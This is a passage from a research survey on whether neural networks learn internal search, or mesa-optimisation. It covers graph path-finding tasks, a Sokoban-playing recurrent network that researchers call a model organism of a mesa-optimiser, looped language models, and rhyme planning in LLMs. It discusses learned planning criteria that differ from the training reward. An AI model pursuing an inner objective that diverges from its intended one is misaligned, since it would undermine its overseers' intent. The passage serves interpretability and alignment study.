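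The remaining loss gives the network little guidance. To choose the first node, the network has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and tracing most of it does not help. If each of five internal steps could be any of ten operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work, and all the others would predict about as badly as guessing. This is an extreme case of the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised, that a partial search may be no better than no search.

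The experiments confirmed both parts of this explanation. On graphs with d arms, transformers chose the correct first node about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, did the same. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

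The tree-climbing network had also seen the correct prefix during training. It probably succeeded because a tree can fork again further down, and copying the next edge doesn't work at a fork. Some of those forks are only a step or two from the goal, so even a short climb improves some predictions.

### Ways to teach the first choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. The first was to train on the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. This worked well, even for networks trained from scratch, but it removes the need for search, because the network can find each node on the way back with a simple lookup.

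The second replaced the correct nodes in the input with uninformative placeholders, so the network had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. On most graphs, it could not even fit the training data. On some easier ones, it fit the training data and also found the goal on new graphs. It learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was building the backward procedure one step at a time.

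Other researchers found that smaller changes could be enough. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that networks could learn the task from correct prefixes in some other settings, for example when the training data included the same graph with different goals. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then masked only some of the correct nodes, or replaced them with random ones. If the second node is missing, the network has to find the third from the goal, which takes fewer steps than finding the first, so the task now includes easier versions of itself. This worked on small graphs but less well on larger ones.

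Frydenlund concludes that the original failure does not show that next-token prediction is insufficient for planning. That seems right, since masking is a common addition to ordinary training. The result still matters for mesa-optimisation because it shows that a small detail of training can prevent search from developing.

Several later methods train a network to predict more than the next node. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks that predicted two tokens at once developed attention patterns that started from the goal, while those that predicted one did not. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), the method in the title was the only one of six to solve graphs with five arms of length five. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*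 (2025) points out that some researchers generate new graphs for every batch, which makes the task easier than training on the original fixed set of 200,000.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node. Each network trained on arms of a single length, so it had no easier cases to learn from. An eight-layer transformer learned to handle arms of three nodes but failed at four, and adding layers, width or attention heads did not help. In most of its successes, attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre, as backward chaining would require, whereas in its failures attention was spread evenly over the graph.

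| Network | Layers | Training data | Look-ahead learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 | Trees with forks at various distances from the goal | 5 steps by climbing, some longer paths by joining pieces |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | Balanced graphs with every length up to 20 | 20 steps |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 | Stars with arms of one length | 3 steps |

The network with the most layers looked ahead the least, so the number of layers cannot explain these differences. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast with the balanced graphs to the mixture of lengths, which lets a network learn to look two steps ahead, then three, because each extra step repeats the same operation. If every example needs six steps, learning the first two does not improve the network's predictions.

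Large language models had the same difficulty. After further training on the task, GPT-4o could look five steps ahead. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because they count any performance detectably better than guessing. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, so the models were capable of longer searches than they could learn from long problems alone.

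The mixture of easy and hard cases is therefore especially important for a predictor trained on text. Gradient descent has to learn search gradually, and easy cases can make this possible, but they can also be so common that the network learns little beyond how to solve them, as happened with the random graphs.

### Maps inside maze-solving networks

Research on maze-solving transformers has revealed more about how they represent a maze than about how they choose a route. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used a linear probe to reconstruct an entire maze from the activations at a single token. They also found representations of valid paths, and the network's embeddings of individual squares reflected the squares' positions.

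*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) continued this work with networks trained to predict the solutions of loop-free mazes up to six squares wide, within a seven-by-seven grid. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, and showed that the internal map affects the network's answers. The networks could also use maps with more active features than any that occurred in training.

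A network needs a map like this to search a maze, but it also needs a way to choose a path. These findings therefore answer the first of the four questions about a network and part of the second, but they don't show whether the network compares routes. They also don't settle the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that maze networks will not rediscover standard search algorithms.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

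An internal map can sometimes make search unnecessary. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) returned to the path-star task but used one huge, fixed graph. The networks memorised the graph's edges and trained on the paths to some of the goals, with only the goal as input. For the other goals, they chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with arms of up to ten steps. They succeeded even when they were trained to predict only the first node of each path, which had been hard when the graph was in the input.

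The networks had learned similar vectors for nodes on the same arm. Suppose a goal has the vector (0.9, 0.1), and the first nodes of two arms have (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.74 for the first arm and 0.18 for the second, so the first is the better match. The network can therefore choose an arm with a single comparison instead of tracing a ten-step path.

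This geometric arrangement also competes with a simpler solution, a lookup table of edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that networks typically form the table first. On a tiny graph, this took two steps of gradient descent, while the arrangement took about 100. The arrangement emerged even when the networks trained only on single edges, which the table already predicts.

The usual explanations for displacement, that the new solution takes fewer bits or has smaller weights, do not fit well here. For sparse graphs like these, the table takes at most twice as many bits as the geometric arrangement, and in some versions the same number. Comparing squared weights gives a similar result, and the geometry also appeared without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the cause open and suspect that transformers keep some of the table alongside the geometry.

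Much of a language model's information about the world is stored in its weights, as this graph is. If it stores familiar places or facts in the same way, it might need only a single comparison to answer some questions that seem to require several steps of search. It would still have to trace the connections in a graph that first appeared in its input.

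## Networks that can repeat a computation: a Sokoban player and looped language models

An ordinary transformer tracing a route through an unfamiliar graph needs separate layer weights for each round of tracing. A recurrent network stores the weights for one round and reuses them every time it runs. It can also keep intermediate results from one input to the next, so a search can continue over several passes.

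Researchers have described learned search in most detail in a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its developers trained it by reward, not prediction, so it is not an example of a mesa-optimiser inside a predictor, but it shows what gradient descent can build when a network can easily repeat a computation. Some recent language models also run the same layers several times, but researchers know much less about what happens inside them.

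### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built the network from standard parts, with no game simulator or search algorithm. In the version that most later work studies, three layers each keep a grid of numbers that matches the board. The network runs all three layers three times before every move, which gives it nine layers of computation from three sets of weights, and then carries the grids over to the next move. The layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small set of weights at every square, so the network needs to store a rule such as "continue the route one square to the right" only once for the whole board.

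The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Unlike a predictor, it therefore lost points when a move ruined a later push.

After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait at the start, so that it processed the same board again before its first move.

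They deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, and they took these results as signs of planning. In a smaller experiment, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an expert's moves, which is a prediction task. A larger network again generalised better than a smaller one. However, the later studies of the network's internals used versions trained by reward.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

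Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy and used probes to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next be pushed off it, if at all. Its predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did far worse. When the network had five extra steps before its first move, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely.

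The researchers then changed the network's plans in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. They altered its activations to represent the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as the way to go. After changes to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of attempts when walking and 80.6% when pushing a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

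In concurrent work, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also explained why extra time helps. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, when it didn't get that time it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan covered the remaining boxes.

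The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and letting it compute for six steps before its first move removes about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training therefore rewarded the network for delaying a move until it had computed more.

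### How the network extends and abandons a route

In a second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers. In a "box-right" channel, a high number at a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. They found that 59 channels hold parts of the plan. When they erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

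The network builds a route in these channels by a few local operations:

- It marks squares next to boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends of routes.
- One set of weights extends a route straight ahead by a square, and a weaker set extends it around a corner. They work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
- Walls produce negative numbers, and the same weights carry these back along the route, erasing it.
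- Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

Working from both ends of a route saves time. At one square per round, a 12-square route takes six rounds instead of 12.

One of their test levels, a 20×20 maze with one box and one target, shows these operations together. The network starts one route at the box and another at the target. The route from the target reaches a junction and continues straight instead of turning, because the weights for going straight are stronger. It then meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall. The negative number at that second wall spreads back towards the junction and weakens the choice made there, until the turn becomes the stronger option. The route then grows along the other corridor and meets the one from the box, which completes the plan.

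To test this account, the researchers made the numbers near the second wall positive. The network no longer backed out of the dead end, and its plan went through the wall. Across 512 other levels, the same change kept a route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for moves within about ten steps. Negative numbers have other uses in the channels for nearer moves, which may explain the lower figure.

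The network can also reject a route that no wall blocks. In one of the levels that Bush and colleagues designed, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the player unable to get behind it or to reach another box. Within a few rounds, the network changed its plan to a longer route that left the corridor open. Negative signals from walls do not obviously account for this, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they have reverse-engineered only part of the network. For example, they cannot explain what makes it switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

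### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network probably did not perform search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They had seen the network change its plan, but had not found it holding two plans at once or assigning a value to a plan. The number of extra steps a level needed also did not correlate with how much work A\* did on it.

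The 2025 analysis found both of the missing parts. On a level with two equally good routes for a box (down then right, or right then down), both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of comparison than any published for the chess network Leela, because the competition here came from training rather than from the design of the output.

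However, the network's criterion for choosing between competing routes is crude. It seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. No part of the network measures length, but short routes usually win because they take fewer rounds to build.

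Applying the four questions about a network to the Sokoban player shows that it represents future moves, that those representations cause its actions, and that it compares routes on at least some levels. Its goal can change only in a limited sense. It accepts boxes and targets in new places, but its preference for routes that connect early is spread through the weights that build those routes, so a researcher could not simply substitute another criterion.

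The network still relies on heuristics. Its preference for going straight determines which route it tries first, much as Wentworth expected heuristics to guide an efficient search.

The weights that make the directions compete formed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. Before that, the directions tended to reinforce each other slightly. This shows when one part of the search arose, but not that search displaced a set of rules, because the researchers tracked these weights and not what the network had relied on before.

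### A model organism of a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a model organism of mesa-optimisation, by analogy with species such as fruit flies, which biologists study because they are simple enough to understand and share features with more complicated species. The network has about 1.29 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2. Through gradient descent, it learned a planning process and a way of valuing plans that differs from its training reward. In the experiment with two half-finished routes, the longer route needs six more pushes, which reduce the reward by 0.6 points at 0.1 points per step, but the network's internal values did not reflect this difference.

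They conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and contrast their network with the transformers that fit regression models, which optimise but don't act on anything. In slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and describe what they found as "sort of a value function". The qualification is fair, because Hubinger and colleagues required an objective explicitly represented within the system. The Sokoban network represents how promising each local move is, but has no separate score for a complete plan. It is a convincing example if the definition allows values spread across a route, but a borderline one if the network must compute a score and then maximise it.

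The mismatch in values is also small. Preferring the first complete route usually gives a short one, and shorter routes earn more reward. The example therefore shows that an inner criterion can differ from the outer one, but not that the difference leads to harmful behaviour.

### Repeating layers or adding new ones

If a network can learn search only by storing the instructions once and reusing them, networks that can't repeat a computation should fail to learn it. Guez and colleagues compared different ways of arranging nine layers of computation per move. They also tested a feedforward network, which carries no information from one move to the next.

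| Network | Reuses layers within a move | Keeps its state between moves | Levels solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, run three times | Yes | Yes | 99% ordinary, 91.5% medium |
| Nine layers, run once | No | Yes | Similar on ordinary, 94% medium |
| One layer, run nine times | Yes | Yes | Fewer than three layers run three times |
| Large feedforward network | No | No | 96% ordinary |

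The nine separate layers learned more slowly at first but ended up level or slightly ahead. A single layer run nine times did worse, probably because it has too few weights to hold everything the task needs. Repetition therefore sped up learning in this experiment, but it was not enough by itself.

The comparison only partly tests the weight-sharing objection, because the network with nine separate layers still reuses all of them at the next move. A feedforward network is a better test because it must plan from scratch at each move, using each layer once. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network's representation of its plan affects its moves. These results count against the claim that gradient descent cannot coordinate separate copies of a planning step. But all these networks share weights across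 the squares of the board, so they need a separate copy of the step for each layer, not for each square.

The number of training levels also mattered. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels than networks trained on 900,000 did on theirs. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. The balanced graphs gave transformers a similar progression. Easy levels may help because a network that can repeat a step still has to find that step during training.

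### Language models that loop

A looped language model applies the same idea to text. It feeds the output of a block of layers back into the block several times before predicting a token. A block of four layers run six times does 24 layers of computation with the weights of four. Each round passes its full list of activations to the next without converting them to words, so researchers often call this latent reasoning. Almost all publicly released language models lack such loops.

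*Looped Transformers*, an online primer, reports that Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained language models with recurrent depth that improved when they ran for more rounds after training. The Sokoban player gained similarly from waiting. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models that also learn how much depth to use. The company Fin describes a network with only 7 million parameters that reached 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, by looping over its internal state. That score was far above those of other networks its size. These results suggest that repetition can replace many separate weights for some problems.

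Repeating the computation more times does not always help. The Sokoban player's gains began to shrink after about 16 extra steps. *LoopFormer* (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026) starts from the question of whether looped language models can work with different amounts of computation "without collapsing".

Improvement over several rounds is also weak evidence of search, because the transformers that fit regression models improved step by step without comparing alternative answers. According to the primer, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that sharing weights helped transformers learn such iterative optimisation procedures with far fewer parameters. This supports the idea that repetition reduces the number of parameters needed for learned optimisation, but these procedures refine a single answer.

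*From Growing to Looping* provides some evidence about what happens inside language models by comparing looped models with models whose middle layers were duplicated during training to make them deeper. Both kinds come to rely more on their late layers and show patterns that recur with each pass through the repeated block, and the paper attributes the gains of both to "a common form of iterative computation". Looping the middle layers of a deepened model improved accuracy on some basic reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, even though the model had never trained with loops. Training can therefore make a block useful to run again even if nobody intended it to.

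None of this identifies competing candidates or a criterion for choosing among them. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues note in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that few researchers have studied how the internal dynamics of looped models differ from those of ordinary ones. Iterative refinement is currently the best-supported description of looped language models, and search in them remains largely untested. Based on the Sokoban work, evidence of search would be that two possible answers are active in an early round, one suppresses the other in a later round, and both remain if the connection between them is cut.

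### Search written out as text

Ordinary language models can also get more serial steps by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Jeddi and colleagues count this as a loop, since the same network runs again for every token. The main difference is that a looped model passes the full activations of a late layer back to an early one, while written reasoning passes only the chosen token from the last layer back to the first.

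Suppose the road between B and C is closed on the ring of five towns, and a model has to find a route from A to C. It could write "A to B; B to C is closed; back to A; A to E; E to D; D to C; so start with E". Each step takes one or two lookups in the list of open roads, which a few layers can perform. The model generates a route, rejects it and tries another, but this search is spread across the text it writes, and each forward pass does only a small part of it.

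Such a record of a search is also easier to learn from than the finished answer. The path-star task was hard to learn because tracing only part of an arm brought no benefit. If the training text spells out every step, the loss falls as soon as the network learns any one of them. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of A\* searches. However, Saparov and colleagues found that written steps do not guarantee success on large graphs.

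Models can also develop such habits through reward. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban player's revised plans with the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. They add that most research on reasoning in neural networks has relied on observing behaviour. A written search shows that a model can produce the steps of a search, but does not show what the model computes between them.

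### Whether written search replaces hidden search or teaches it

One argument is that written reasoning makes training less likely to produce search inside the network. If a model can spread a search over a hundred tokens, each forward pass needs to do only a small part of it, and a deep search built into the layers would add little. The Sokoban player's pacing fits this argument, because the network stopped walking in circles when it was given time to compute without having to move. The analogy is limited, though, because the Sokoban player used that time to plan inside its activations, whereas a language model can write its reasoning out.

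The opposing argument is that learning to predict written search prepares a model for hidden search. To predict a record of a search well, a model has to learn which options to try, how to recognise a dead end and where to go back to. A hidden search would need the same components, and the model can learn each one separately from the record, which provides a gradual path to hidden search. Once a network has these components, it may benefit from doing two or three steps in one pass. For instance, a writer might skip a step that seemed obvious, and the model then has to work out the missing step to predict what follows. Training that rewards short answers would also encourage the model to combine steps.

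The existing evidence is not enough to decide between them. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 looked slightly further ahead than the older GPT-4o, even with its written reasoning switched off. Practice at written reasoning might have contributed to the difference, but the models differ in many other ways. Late in training, the Sokoban player slowly came to benefit less from extra time on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had become better at judging when to pause, though the decline could also look like a skill being internalised.

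A more direct experiment would train two identical transformers on the same graphs, one on answers alone and the other on answers preceded by a written search, then test both on answering immediately, without writing out a search. If training on written searches teaches a transformer to search internally, the second should look further ahead in a single pass than the first. It should do no better, or even worse, if it learns to rely on writing instead.

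## Language models that plan words ahead

A language model can also prepare for later words inside its activations, without first writing out any reasoning. Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying this because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense. John Maxwell's 2020 argument that GPT-3 might run an internal beam search also relied on a rhyme. Researchers have since found that when some language models write couplets, a rhyming word is represented in their activations well before they write it.

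### Rhymes that are active before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

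Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model was most likely to continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them, and the "rabbit" features later contributed to the choice of the final word.

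Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made other rhymes, such as "habit", much more likely. Adding a feature for "green" could make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same changes at any other token had no effect.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like", three words before "rabbit". Without the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

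The researchers then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. Three of the four "green" lines they print needed little preparation because they end in "and green", as in "who tried to be helpful and green". Other lines build up to the word, such as one about pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". One "rabbit" line that they list as a success ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent a meaning as well as a word.

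Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some of the features or the model does not always plan. They describe their examples as success cases, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these two effects into a definition. A model plans if it contains a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

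- The representation causes the model to write that word more than one token later (forward planning).
- It also causes the model to write words in between that prepare for the planned one (backward planning).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be only forward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. Backward planning, in which the planned word influences the words before it, is the counterpart of look-ahead in the chess network Leela.

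### "A" or "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose between "a" and "an" only if it has some information about the noun.

Of the 458 descriptions in the dataset, 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an", so a model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article, which is the share of cases needing that article where the model predicted it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model did for "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a", and recall for "an" rose smoothly with size between those and the 14-billion-parameter model.

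Smaller models sometimes worked out the later word but failed to use it. In a second task, a prompt might describe five dogs, four of which left. Some models could calculate that one remained but still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features in the Qwen-3 models for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated further features that promoted "an". When a model had chosen the right article, setting the planned-word features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When a model had chosen the wrong one, multiplying these features by five sharply raised that probability, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help.

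Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The models seem to predict "a" by default and to need the planned noun mainly when that default is wrong. They still get "a" right without the planning features, so the stored default has survived alongside look-ahead, contrary to what we would expect from the handover condition.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation for these results, that the features for "accountant" directly raise the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. They amplified the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. This harmed the predictions as often as it helped, so the effect depends on the intermediate features that promote the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb also has to agree with a later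 word.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models planned less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second line. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

The larger models mostly seem to begin the second line with little planning for the rhyme. Partway through, features that indicate the line is nearing its end direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then copies features for the first line's final sound into the second line, where they make a rhyming word more likely.

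To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified features for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

The researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the new second line and the original one, then steering the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each. If the new line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have led to that rhyme more often than the original line did, but both led to it about equally often. Without steering, the model completed the new line with the *original* rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

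In some couplets, the models did plan over a shorter distance. For example, a feature for "night" could become active just before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer the models' continuations of 100 simple children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and the larger ones more often worked it into a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations made sense, contained the word and led up to it. The result depended on how strongly the researchers steered, and such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

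Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of preparation needs its own mechanism. Teacher forcing may also weaken the incentive to plan, since a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may favour planning more, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

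### A more positive result from 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about couplets. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and reported backward planning in all of them, though less in the smaller ones.

Their method does not need a transcoder. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "sick" or "pain". To steer between two families, they averaged the activations at the end of each family's first lines and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token to move the model from one rhyme to the other. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

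To look for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For example, a model that sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no first line to rhyme with, so if it still writes "trick", the rest of the second line must favour that word. Models chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

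A shared topic could explain some of this. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may lead to "light" without any planning. Steering partly avoids this problem because the first line stays the same. But the steering vector is an average over whole lines, so it may contain information about the lines' usual topics as well as their final sounds.

The result probably also differs from Hanna and Ameisen's because the interventions differed. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features they had identified as representing sounds, and their rule for finding these missed a fair number. Maar and colleagues shifted the whole activation, and chose the layer and token where steering worked best. The tests also differed, since Maar and colleagues compared a line with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen examined whether the steered line was better preparation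 than the original.

Both sets of results are compatible with planning a few words ahead. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". When the researchers copied only two attention heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run, they recovered 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line.

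Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of a question, for instance from the answer "eye" to the answer "heart". The article before the answer shifted from "an" towards "a" in all 23 models. Some were base models, which have had no further training as assistants. These showed weaker planning, which suggests that training to predict text is enough to produce some planning.

### Where the rhyme is stored and where the model uses it

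The steering results don't show where in the network a plan is located. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the places where they could read the rhyme with the places where changing it affected the output. They used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

First they trained probes to predict the final word of the second line from the activations at the newline, which comes eight tokens earlier on average. In the largest models, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. The gap grew with model size in all three model families, and in Gemma 3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

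They then used activation patching. One prompt might end its first line with "fright" and a second with "fear". Ma and Rui copied activations from the second run into the first, either at the last word or at the newline, and counted how often the resulting line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of patching every layer at once.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
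|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used the information at the newline. Patching the last word worked in its early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, which is about where patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which together recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the newline in the best single layer. These figures all come from five pairs of prompts, and results varied considerably between pairs.

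The high figures for the last word are not strong evidence of planning, because replacing every activation at "fright" with those for "fear" is close to changing the word in the prompt. A model that retrieved the rhyme from the first line only at the end of the line it was writing would respond in the same way. The same objection weakens some of Maar and colleagues' evidence for forward planning, since steering at the last word worked in most of their models, typically in the lower layers. It does not apply to their evidence about the words in between.

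The newline results are more specific because the newline is the same token in both prompts. A patch there can change the rhyme only if the model has moved information to that position and later uses it. Even so, the Gemma model may have moved only information about a sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words.

### Probes that predict future text

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, probes could detect the rhyme at the newline, but the models hardly used that information there. It may be a by-product of attention to the last word.

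The same doubt applies to several earlier studies that Hanna and Ameisen review. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write stories, probed the models' activations at the prompt for information about the text to come, and treated successful probes as evidence of planning. Pochinkov (2025) decoded a paragraph's topic from activations just before the paragraph began, and Pal and colleagues (2023) decoded individual future tokens.

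Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can be predictable without planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model only has to add two each time. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a story about a dragon, a probe could use the word "dragon" to predict much of the story's vocabulary, even if the model had not planned any of the plot.

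Exact words are harder to predict than topics. When Ma and Rui applied their probes to ordinary text instead of couplets, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. This fits nostalgebraist's comparison between text and the weather. Rhymes are an exception because the first line of a couplet severely restricts a word that is still some distance away.

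### Several candidates or one word

Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began its line, so it had at least two candidate words. Whether it searched depends on how it chose between them.

The simplest possibility is association. Suppose a word gets 3 points for rhyming with "grab it" and 2 points for being related to carrots.

| Candidate | Rhyme | Topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
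| rabbit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| habit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| cabbage | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A network can produce these totals by letting sound features and topic features both activate word features, without considering what the rest of the line would be. This is a search on a loose reading of the 2019 definition, because the network scores several options and picks the one with the highest score. But the same description would also fit remembering a word from two clues.

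Maxwell's beam search would also choose a word partly by whether a good line could lead up to it. None of the couplet experiments shows this kind of scoring. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit", but the rhyme features could have activated "habit" without the model comparing the two lines.

The "green" experiment gives some evidence against such a check. "Green" does not rhyme with "light" or "fall", so a model that checked its planned word against the poem's demands should have rejected it. In most cases, the model still wrote a line that ended in the added word. The intervention may have been strong enough to overwhelm a check, but the result suggests that the mechanism for writing towards a word works with whatever word is there. On the fourth of the earlier questions about a network, the target can be changed fairly freely, but comparison remains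 unproven.

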